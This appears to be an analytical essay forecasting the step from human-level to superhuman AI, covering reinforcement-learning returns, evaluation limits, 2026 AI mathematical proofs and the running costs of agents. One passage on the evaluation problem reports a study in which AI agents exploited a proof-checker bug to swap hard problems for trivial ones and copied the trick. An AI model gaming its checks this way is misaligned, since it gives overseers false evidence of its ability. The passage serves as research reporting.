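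The ceiling is not fixed, however. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other changes mainly affected how fast the model approached it. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely matched the next 50,000 when extended, so developers can estimate the ceiling in advance and change the method or the model before they reach it.

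Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps, both on its training tasks and on tasks it had not seen. Meta also penalized long reasoning during training. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again by thinking longer. So more reinforcement learning does not always increase run-time compute. These results cover only one model, and they can't be used to check Ord's ratio because Meta's charts show training steps instead of operations.

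### New skills or better use of old ones

A model can become more accurate by learning a new way to solve a problem or by choosing a known way more often. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) cites researchers who think current reinforcement learning only makes models choose known ways more often. If so, it might never take a model far beyond what it learned from human text. One test is to give the model many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. If the earlier version solves just as many problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, the training has mainly made the model more reliable.

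In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen and Gemma models they had trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but worse with 1,024. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task at which the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, training raised success from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

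They also compared Qwen's strategies on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model never used in its 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, the original model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used binary search, a much faster method, in 11 of 16 attempts. The original model may still have been able to use these strategies, because a strategy that it chooses 2 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts in 72 percent of cases.

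In chess, researchers can measure the probability that a model gives to each move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, the models became more likely to choose correct moves they already preferred. On hard puzzles, they sometimes found correct moves they had almost never chosen before, though training also reinforced some wrong moves.

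For forecasting, whether training teaches a model new skills or makes very unlikely old ones more likely may matter less than the debate suggests. If a model would find a brilliant strategy once in a million attempts and training raises this to one in ten, the developer has gained a useful ability, whether or not it counts as new. But reinforcement learning is limited to rewarding what the model tries. If the chance of success is one in a billion, the model may never succeed during training, in which case there is nothing to reinforce.

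Pretraining helps with this by making good attempts more likely. Shen and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a roughly constant amount to the success rate, and that this amount grew about in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A language model with one billion parameters behaved similarly when pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. A shortage of text could therefore reduce the returns to reinforcement learning as well. But as the total budget grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning also grew, rising from 5 to 32 percent for a chess model with 20 million parameters.

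### Who marks superhuman work?

Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable score for each attempt. Games have rules that determine the winner, and programmers can write tests for code. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. These checks are quick and take little compute, and they work just as well on an answer that no person could have found.

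Business strategy has no quick, reliable check. The result of a decision may take years to appear, it depends partly on luck and competitors, and nobody can rerun the same year with a different choice. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 scored attempts to learn and a developer can run 1,000 at a time. If each attempt takes a minute to score, scoring them all takes ten minutes. If each takes a year, as it might for a business plan or a long biological experiment, scoring them all takes ten years, even with faster chips.

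Human judges can fill part of the gap, because it is often easier to recognise good work than to produce it. But their mistakes matter more as the work gets harder. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and f the chance that a judge accepts a wrong one. If the judge accepts every right answer, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Chance that an attempt is right | Judge accepts no wrong answers | Judge accepts 1% of wrong answers | Judge accepts 5% of wrong answers |
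|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 69% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 2% |

A judge that accepts 1 in 20 wrong answers is tolerable when the model succeeds fairly often. On problems at the edge of the model's ability, correct answers are so rare that almost all the answers this judge accepts are wrong, and training on them would teach the model to make convincing mistakes. The judge will probably also be less accurate on superhuman work, because people may be unable to follow it.

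Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the evaluation problem. Developers need a way to score general ability that works above human level and that they can expand as fast as the AI improves. Without one, progress could stall, or training could produce systems that exploit flaws in the scoring.

In one study, even mathematics was vulnerable to cheating. Agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents pointed out the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish anyone. The fault was in the checking software, which its developers could repair. A flaw in how people judge strategy or scientific importance would be much harder to find.

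One possible remedy is to generate new tests automatically, for example through contests between AI systems. Another is to score systems on an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, but those scores arrive slowly and are very noisy. AI systems can also help human judges by looking for errors. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general superhuman intelligence, rather than a collection of tests for particular skills.

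### The abstraction barrier

A reliable score would not be enough if models cannot form new ideas. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes that models may face an abstraction barrier. People have already turned their observations into concepts such as force, cause and gene, and language models learn these concepts from text. Under this hypothesis, models can recombine these concepts faster and more thoroughly than people do, but can't form new ones from raw observation.

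Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but no person of that period could have done it either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries and many people with increasingly good instruments. A fairer test would give a large group of AI agents the same instruments, let them run experiments and read one another's work, and compare their progress with that of human scientists. Training through interaction might also get around the barrier, since AlphaZero learned Go without any human concepts of good play, although it started with the exact rules.

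If the barrier exists, a single AI system might level off near human level however much compute its developer adds. Large groups of agents could still do superhuman work by dividing it up. Systems that form their own concepts would have to test them against the physical world, so the time from human-level to superhuman AI would depend more on the speed of experiments than on the growth of effective compute.

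### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics can be used to test these worries directly. If models levelled off near the ability of the people who wrote their training text, they should fail on problems that the best of those people failed to solve for decades.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes it as unreadable to humans. Alpöge posted it as Lean code, which computers can read. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000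 modules passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture from 1979 concerns two ways of calculating a single number from a square table of numbers. As Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains, both start by picking one number from each row, without using any column twice, and multiplying the picks together. They then combine the products from every possible way of picking. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant adds some and subtracts the others. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row:

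determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large tables. The new proofs, which a computer has checked in Lean, show that no method using only addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent comparably fast. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that for more than 40 years, nobody had proved that the permanent of a table with m rows takes more than about m² × log m steps. The new lower bound exceeds every fixed power of m. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, lists Claude as its only author and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's proof has 440,000 lines.

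The two AI companies' proofs that VP≠VNP share some ideas but differ at key points, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). In the article, Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, says the work goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Varun Kanade of Oxford says the more famous P versus NP problem, which concerns ordinary computation, will still need new methods.

These results show that, at least in mathematics, AI is not limited to the level of the people who wrote its training text. They also show that such work needs little human judgment when a computer can check it. Lean confirms that each step follows from the last, but a person still has to check that the definitions and final statement match the theorem mathematicians had in mind. That is much less work than checking a quarter of a million pages.

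They are weaker evidence about the returns to training. We can't tell from a proof how much of the success came from a better model and how much from a long and expensive search. With a perfect checker, a developer can try many problems and publish only the successes, so even a model with a low success rate could produce a famous proof. People also supplied some of the ideas. Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September, Tristan Buckmaster described progress that he and Alpöge had made using a programme begun by two other mathematicians. In August, Anthropic presented a new result connected with the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how Claude can extend mathematicians' ideas.

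The results also count against the abstraction barrier, but only in its stronger form. Methods that go far beyond what specialists had are hard to describe as mere repetition. But any proof in Lean combines existing axioms and rules, so a defender of the barrier can call even the most original proof a recombination. Stronger evidence would be mathematicians using new concepts from these proofs to solve other problems, and it will take time to see whether they do. The hypothesis is also mainly about forming concepts from observations of the physical world, and pure mathematics does not require such observations.

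Outside mathematics, the evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and on many other kinds of task one model got better while the other got worse. Meta's model improved on tasks it had not seen, but Meta does not say how different these were from the training tasks. The best model beat the human experts in TasteVal, where feedback was quick, but models did less well on the open-ended tasks in Epoch AI's tests of its own work.

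Because an ASI must be superhuman at almost all intellectual tasks, the fields with the slowest or least reliable feedback could determine how long it takes to get from human-level AI to ASI. Developers can make feedback in some of these fields faster and more reliable, closer to that in mathematics. For example, they can train a model to forecast events that happened after its training text ends, and score the forecasts against what happened. They can score a forecast of a company's sales last year this way, but not an estimate of what those sales would have been if the company had entered a different market.

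## What would the first human-level agents cost to run?

In 2021 OpenAI charged 6 cents for 750 words from GPT-3, then its leading language model. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a post on the forum LessWrong from that year, considers a hypothetical human-level model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, roughly the increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3. If the price rises in proportion to the number of parameters, 750 words would cost $60, about what a good human writer charges.

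The post responded to people who expected the first human-level model to change the world almost immediately because its developer could run countless cheap copies. At $60 for 750 words, the copies would be expensive, and there would also be too few of them. The author suggested that a transformative model would need more copies than there are people (about eight billion), and running those would take many new supercomputers. A later edit presents the argument as a warning that running costs could be a bottleneck, since nobody knew how they would develop.

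### Price and hardware cost

Commenters replied that the $60 figure was based on OpenAI's price and that the hardware cost far less. GPT-3 takes about 500 billion operations per word, or 3.75 × 10¹⁴ for 750 words. A customer who reserved one of Amazon's eight-chip servers for three years paid $11.57 an hour. At full speed, that server would have processed 750 words for about 0.024 cents, which matches one commenter's estimate of a 250-fold gap between price and hardware cost.

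That gap is a maximum because chips rarely run at full speed. A service that has to handle sudden demand also needs chips at short notice, which the same commenter said cost about ten times as much as reserved ones.

| Basis of the cost | 750 words from GPT-3 | 750 words from a model 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's price in 2021 | 6 cents | $60 |
| Reserved chips, full speed | 0.024 cents | $0.24 |
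| Reserved chips, about a quarter of full speed | 0.1 cents | $1 |
| Short-notice chips, about a quarter of full speed | 1 cent | $10 |

Even in the last row, the hardware accounts for only a sixth of the price. One commenter expected competition, especially from open-source projects, to push prices down towards the cost of renting the hardware.

Another commenter said that developers can compress a large model, for example by distillation, which trains a smaller, cheaper model on the large model's outputs. The post's author countered with an experiment in which distilling a model to a fifth of its size lost most of what the larger model had gained. The commenter answered that in the same research, a model with 99 percent of the parameters removed still kept about a third of the gain. The commenter also recalled that for a few months in mid-2016, a Go program of master strength cost more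 to run than a human master.

According to a third reply, the first human-level model might be expensive, but this would not matter for long. Even if it took a million times the compute of GPT-3, developers would soon have a model beyond the best humans, and could also run it much faster than human thought. The author doubted that it would run this fast, because larger models take longer to respond. The reply also assumes a short interval between human-level and superhuman AI. If the interval lasts three years, the developer has to pay the first agent's running costs for that long.

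### From tokens to an hourly wage

In 2023 a participant in another LessWrong discussion converted token prices into a wage. GPT-4 had cost at least $100 million to train, and the forecast under discussion put the training of a human-level model at tens of billions, about 300 times as much. The calculation multiplies GPT-4's price of 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens by the same factor, and treats the model's output as a stream of thought at the speed of human speech, 130 words a minute:

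$0.06 × 300 = $18 per 1,000 tokens

130 words a minute ÷ 0.75 words per token × 60 minutes = 10,400 tokens an hour

10.4 × $18 ≈ $187 an hour

That is about $374,000 over a 2,000-hour working year, far too much for most jobs but less than OpenAI's software engineers reportedly earned.

The factor of 300 is the weak step, because under the square-root rule only part of that increase would go into model size. One reply suggested 15 times the parameters and 20 times the data. The price would then be 90 cents per 1,000 tokens, or about $9 an hour. The reply gave about $15 an hour, but the formula does not produce that figure.

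Speaking pace is also a poor guide to how fast agents work. An hour of output at that pace costs only 42 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens. But the previous version generates about 62 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of test results. That is 224,000 tokens an hour, more than 20 times speaking pace, and at $50 per million tokens it costs $11 an hour.

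A developer would also run many copies at once. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a leading model, a LessWrong commenter estimated that 50 copies, each generating text a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year. At Fable 5.1's speed and price, they would cost about $1.2 million a year, or about $25,000 each.

Those figures leave out reading, which can cost more than writing in a long job. An agent works in steps, such as opening a file or running a test, and the model's input at each step includes everything so far. An agent that takes 200 steps with an average of 100,000 tokens of earlier text processes 20 million input tokens, which cost $200 at Fable 5.1's standard input price of $10 per million. Developers avoid most of this work by storing the results of earlier processing, and they charge less for stored text. With Fable 5.1's discount of 98 percent, the same reading costs about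 $4.

### Does an hour of work get more expensive as tasks get longer?

The price of having a model write a page has hardly changed since 2021, and 750 words from Fable 5.2 cost 4 cents. Bills have grown because agents use far more tokens. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates that over about seven years, models became 4,000 times larger and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold.

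Ord asked whether agents were becoming more expensive relative to people. He took the cost of running an agent on the longest task it can do with 50 percent reliability, and divided it by the hours a person would need for that task. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in five minutes.

He applied this to a chart from METR that shows how an agent's time horizon grows as it spends more on tokens. Each agent's hourly cost reaches a minimum, after which extra spending brings diminishing returns. The lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

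Agents were much more expensive near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost almost 25 times as much. o3 cost about $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, the longest it could manage, or $525 per attempt, and half of those attempts failed.

Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He warned against relying on the OpenAI figures, because METR seemed to have estimated them from the price of o1, and the true costs could be several times lower. If the true costs were a third of those estimates, o3's hardest tasks would cost about as much per hour as a human engineer.

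In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and “larger tasks use more compute”*, Greenblatt separates two reasons why an agent may cost more to run. It may be doing a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. If one agent does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does a ten-hour task for $40, the bill is ten times as high, but both agents cost about 3 percent of an engineer's wage. Developers could repeat that improvement without making agents less competitive. If the successor instead needs $400, it costs 33 percent of the engineer's wage, and another increase of that size would make it more expensive than a person.

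Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from agents doing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost. He thought the exceptions probably included the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In fields where answers are easy to check, he expected agents could often keep improving with more spending, perhaps doubling their time horizon for eight times the compute. Since a person would also take twice as long on the longer task, each doubling would make the agent four times as expensive relative to a person. An agent that starts at 3 percent of human cost could take on tasks about six times as long before it cost as much as a person.

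A later reanalysis of METR's data, posted on LessWrong, supports Greenblatt. Leading models completed tasks near their 50 percent time horizon for about 3 percent of what a human would cost, and this share had not risen as models improved. With spending capped at 1/32 of human cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months.

GPT-5's median cost for a successful task of one to two hours was $1.29, a small fraction of Ord's estimate. Ord takes the spending limit an agent needs to reach its full time horizon and divides it by that horizon. This overstates the cost of an hour of work, because the horizon depends partly on successes at much longer tasks, and the limit has to be high enough to cover those too.

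The 3 percent figure is probably too favourable to the agents, since it counts only successful attempts, and agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. It also leaves out the cost of checking their work. But the direct measurements are better evidence of typical costs than a method that inflates those costs by a factor that varies by model.

Ord's high figures may still be relevant to the first human-level agent. A developer could reach human level early by running an existing model for as long as extra reasoning improves its results, and costs rise fastest at those lengths. The first human-level agent might then be expensive even if ordinary agents of the time were cheap.

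### What tasks cost in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, publishes the average cost per task for its Intelligence Index, a set of general-ability tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports Artificial Analysis's figures for AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office work that includes analysing spreadsheets based on thousands of files. The table also includes an Artificial Analysis figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cited by the cloud-computing company DoiT.

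| Model | Test | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Intelligence Index, mid-2026 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Intelligence Index, mid-2026 | $1.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Intelligence Index, mid-2026 | $2.03 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Intelligence Index, mid-2026 | $2.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Intelligence Index, later version | $10.85 |
| Claude Opus 5 | AA-Briefcase | $17.79 |
| Claude Fable 5 | AA-Briefcase | $22.30 |

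The $10.85 for Fable 5.1 comes from the later version of the index, which has different tasks, so it does not show that costs quadrupled. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more than Fable 5 on the same tasks, although Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75 percent.

At $120 an hour, $17.79 pays for about nine minutes of an engineer's time. So Opus 5 is cheaper than the engineer on any AA-Briefcase task that would take the engineer longer than that, provided its work is good enough to use.

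Token prices alone are a poor guide to the cost of a task. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra matched Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40 percent of the cost per task. On coding tasks, Astra cost about 60 percent as much as Fable 5.1, mainly because it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the test.

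### GitHub's $120,000 rewrite

Short tests do not show what a project lasting months would cost. GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent is a better example. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) recounts that coding agents wrote most of the new version, more than 800,000 lines of Rust code, in about 14.5 weeks, using tokens that cost roughly $120,000. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led the work, while teammates reviewed it and built the connections to other software.

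*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists the Copilot migration among recent rewrites at large companies such as Shopify and X, and argues that AI has fundamentally changed the economics of software engineering.

The agents' hourly cost depends on whether we count the hours Toub worked or the hours of work the agents replaced. At 40 hours a week, Toub would have worked about 580 hours in 14.5 weeks, so the agents cost about $207 for each of his hours, more than Ord's figure of $120 an hour for an engineer. But if five engineers would have needed one to two years to do the job without agents, the agents replaced 10,000 to 20,000 hours of work at $6 to $12 an hour.

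People's time adds to the bill. At $120 an hour, Toub's work cost about $70,000. If his teammates together spent twice as long as he did, the total comes to about $330,000. Five engineers working for one year would have cost $1.2 million.

Rewriting a program suits agents unusually well because the old version defines what the new one has to do. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub did the rewrite in 128 batches and checked it with automated tests and human review. No person read all 800,000 lines, according to Jovanović. Checking the new code would have cost much more without an existing program to compare it against.

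The same is true of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines that an engineer and AI agents translated in under two weeks. Anthropic puts the cost at about $165,000 for 690 million output tokens and 5.9 billion input tokens, not counting stored text. It estimates that translating a million lines used to cost $3 million to $4 million and take four years. Bun's tests were in a language that did not need translating, so the agents could use them to check the new version, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

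### When is an agent cheaper than a person?

A buyer has to pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and for finding out which are which. An agent is cheaper than a person if:

cost per attempt ÷ success rate + total cost of checking < human cost

Suppose a job takes an engineer eight hours, which costs $960 at $120 an hour. An agent costs $100 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and an engineer needs an hour, or $120, to check each attempt. A good result takes two attempts on average, so the agent costs $200 and checking costs $240. The total is $440, less than half the cost of having the engineer do the job.

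If someone checks every attempt, the agent breaks even when its success rate is:

(cost per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ human cost = $220 ÷ $960 ≈ 23 percent

Below that rate, the buyer should give the job to the engineer from the start. The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but an agent that has failed once may keep failing. A cautious buyer could let the agent try once and give the job to the engineer if it fails. With a 50 percent success rate, this costs an average of $100 + $120 + half of $960, or $700. The break-even rate is still 23 percent.

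Undetected errors also cost money. If one in 20 accepted jobs contains a mistake that costs $5,000 to repair, the average job costs $250 more. With repeated attempts, this raises the total from $440 to $690, less than a third of which is the charge for the agent itself.

By Ord's figures, o3 fails this test on tasks at the limit of its ability. Each attempt costs $525 and half of them succeed, so a completed task costs $1,050 before checking, while a person would do the same hour and a half of work for $180. If an agent instead cost 3 percent of human wages, an attempt at the eight-hour job would cost about $29. Checking would then make up about four-fifths of the total cost, so cheaper tokens would hardly reduce it.

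A human-level agent can therefore be too expensive for work that people do cheaply, or that takes almost as long to check as to do, and still be well worth its price for other work. Early customers would mostly use agents for expensive work with reliable tests, such as software and some engineering.

### Paying more than a wage

The break-even rule values work at what a person would charge for it, but a buyer may also benefit from getting it sooner. The most the buyer should pay is then:

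human cost + time saved × value of having the result earlier

If agents finish a software rewrite in 14.5 weeks and a team of five would need a year, the agents save 37.5 weeks. If the new software cuts the company's other costs by $20,000 a week, the time saved is worth $750,000. The company could then justify paying up to $1.95 million for the agents and their supervisors, even though the team would cost only $1.2 million. Fixing a security flaw that attackers are already using could justify a much higher premium. AI companies might pay the most, since faster engineering could help them finish their next model sooner.

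Hiring more people is often a poor substitute for speed, because new staff need time to learn the project and have to coordinate with one another. A company can also run 50 copies of an agent for only one week, which it can't easily do with employees.

A wage may also undervalue long tasks. Under METR's measure, a task that takes twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, a simplification that a participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* calls implausible. If an agent can carry out a whole project, the buyer no longer has to divide it into small tasks and combine the results, so the project could be worth more than the sum of its hours. An agent could then become more expensive per hour and still be a better purchase.

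The first human-level agent may have a smaller speed advantage over people than current models do. If it is very large, it will generate text more slowly, and if it has to think at length to reach human level, each task will take longer. An agent that costs more than a person and works at about the same speed would sell mainly where qualified people are hard to find.

### When chips are scarce

The 2021 commenter who expected competition to push prices down to the cost of hardware assumed that developers could get enough hardware. If a human-level agent has one trillion active parameters and generates 62 tokens a second, each copy needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A large cluster that performs 10¹⁹ useful operations a second could run about 80,000 copies, or fewer in practice, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. Running eight billion copies would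 take about 100,000 such clusters.

If buyers want more copies than the chips can run, the price depends on what they will pay. Suppose the hardware for one agent costs $5 an hour, and buyers have work worth at least $300 an hour per agent for 80,000 agents, at least $60 for 800,000, and at least $15 for eight million.

| Agents the industry's chips can run | Price per hour at which buyers would use them all |
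|---|---|
| 80,000 | $300 |
| 800,000 | $60 |
| 8 million | $15 |

A developer with chips for only 80,000 agents would have far more customers than it could serve if it charged $5. It could raise the price to $300 and still keep all its chips in use, even though its costs had not changed. Competition between several developers would not lower the price much if all of them were short of chips.

Chip owners might take much of the profit. If agents earn $300 an hour on hardware that rents for $5, AI companies will bid against one another for the hardware, and the rent will rise. A developer with its own cluster would avoid the higher rent, but any chips it used to serve customers would be unavailable for training or research. If an hour of research on those chips is worth $100 to the company, selling that hour to a customer for $60 leaves it $40 worse off.

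OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with this kind of pricing. But Astra may also be larger and more expensive to run, and OpenAI does not publish its costs.

A shortage could last for much of the interval. Epoch AI notes that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls quickly, and more efficient models would let the same chips run more copies. But new sites take one to three years to build, and each improvement would also make the agents useful for more jobs. Demand could grow faster than the number of copies the chips can run, keeping the price high even as the hardware cost of each copy fell.

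## How fast would running costs fall, and could the income pay for the successor?

The first human-level agent will probably cost the most to run on the day it goes on sale. If its running cost falls tenfold a year, a job for which it is initially ten times too expensive will be worth giving to it after a year. If the cost falls by only 40 percent a year, that will take four and a half years, which could be longer than the whole interval between human-level and superhuman AI. Published estimates include both rates.

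### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. OpenAI's o4-mini used around 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million to match that score in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year.

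Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at the same range using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated what each model cost to run on a whole test, so a model with cheap tokens that reasons at great length counts as expensive. They left out every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, and fitted this equation to the rest:

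log(cost of running the test) = a + b × performance + c × time

The term c is the rate at which the same performance gets cheaper. The cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because it was based on only 19 models. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the milestone, but it used prices per token and so did not account for the growing number of tokens per answer.

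A study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), found a steeper fall. Emberson and Roodman worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess at different dates over three years. That cost fell 47 percent a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

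Costs fall fastest when an ability is new. In Emberson and Roodman's data, they fall by a factor of 75 a year at first and 4.7 a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models on the science test and 1.7 a year for the lowest. The first company to offer an ability can charge extra until rivals match it, so some of the early fall probably comes from the loss of that premium.

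Genewein and colleagues more cautiously assume that running costs fall by a factor of four each year. They count only cheaper hardware (a factor of about 1.5 a year) and more efficient algorithms (about 3), and leave out price competition. At that rate, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

The lowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which tracked list prices across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026 and adjusted them for the models' ability. The price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, a factor of 1.7, with no measurable fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but this doesn't refute Emberson and Roodman, because Zhu's task data covered only 14 of the 87 models in their series of cheapest options.

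Most of the disagreement about how fast running costs fall is about what to measure. Buyers who keep switching to the cheapest adequate model save much more than the average list price suggests, but those who stay with one model save very little because developers of closed models rarely change prices after release.

Epoch AI illustrates its estimate with a task that the first capable AI can do only for $50,000. At the various rates, its cost would be:

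| Yearly fall | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $3,850 | $296 | $23 |
| 10-fold | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |
| 4-fold | $12,500 | $3,125 | $781 |
| 1.7-fold | $30,000 | $18,000 | $10,800 |

If a person would do the task for $10,000, the agent becomes cheaper after about 8 months at the tenfold rate and 14 months at the fourfold rate. At Zhu's rate it takes more than three years.

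### Where the savings come from

Better hardware accounts for a small part of the fall in running costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the fall from hardware at about 1.3 times a year, compared with 3.22 times (uncertainty range 1.54 to 6.75) from better algorithms. Both figures come from work by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated the algorithmic part from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that host these models compete, so they can't charge much more than the hardware costs. Together, hardware and algorithms cut costs by about 4.2 times a year, close to DeepMind's cautious figure. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the faster fall for closed models to shrinking profit margins.

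Part of the gain from algorithms comes from distilling the agent into a smaller model. A model with a tenth of the parameters costs about a tenth as much to run per token. A developer might therefore sell mostly the smaller model and keep the full-sized agent for the hardest jobs and for producing training examples.

Better serving software gets more work out of the same chips. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI finds this can double the large model's speed at no extra cost. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work.

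Developers can also train a model to reach its answer in fewer tokens, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. These savings multiply, so a successor that has half the active parameters, uses half as many tokens and runs on chips 1.3 times as cost-effective does the same job for less than a fifth of the cost.

Unlike better algorithms, price competition lowers the developer's profit on each hour sold, because it reduces the price but not the cost. Suppose an agent costs $5 an hour to run and sells for $60, for a profit of $55. If better algorithms cut the cost to $1 but competition cuts the price to $3, the profit falls to $2, and the developer would have to sell more than 27 times as many hours to make as much money as before. A rapid fall in price therefore helps customers but can leave the developer with less money for the successor.

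A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors have been paying for part of the fall in prices, because AI companies sell at a loss. If so, prices would rise again once the subsidies ended. The concern is reasonable for closed models but applies less to the open-weight trend, because a company that hosts someone else's model has little reason to subsidise its users for years.

### Why real work may get cheaper more slowly

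All these studies measure ability with benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on them. Distilled models seem more brittle in other work, so a small model that matches a human-level agent's test scores may fail at jobs the agent can do. Models may also have seen some of the test questions in training. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Leaving out those six hardly changed the model ranking, but under one method it roughly halved the estimated yearly fall in price.

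There is probably also a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it. Nobody knows what that size is. If a human-level agent has one trillion active parameters and the minimum is 100 billion, shrinking the model can cut running costs by at most a factor of ten. Any further savings must come from better hardware, better serving software and shorter reasoning.

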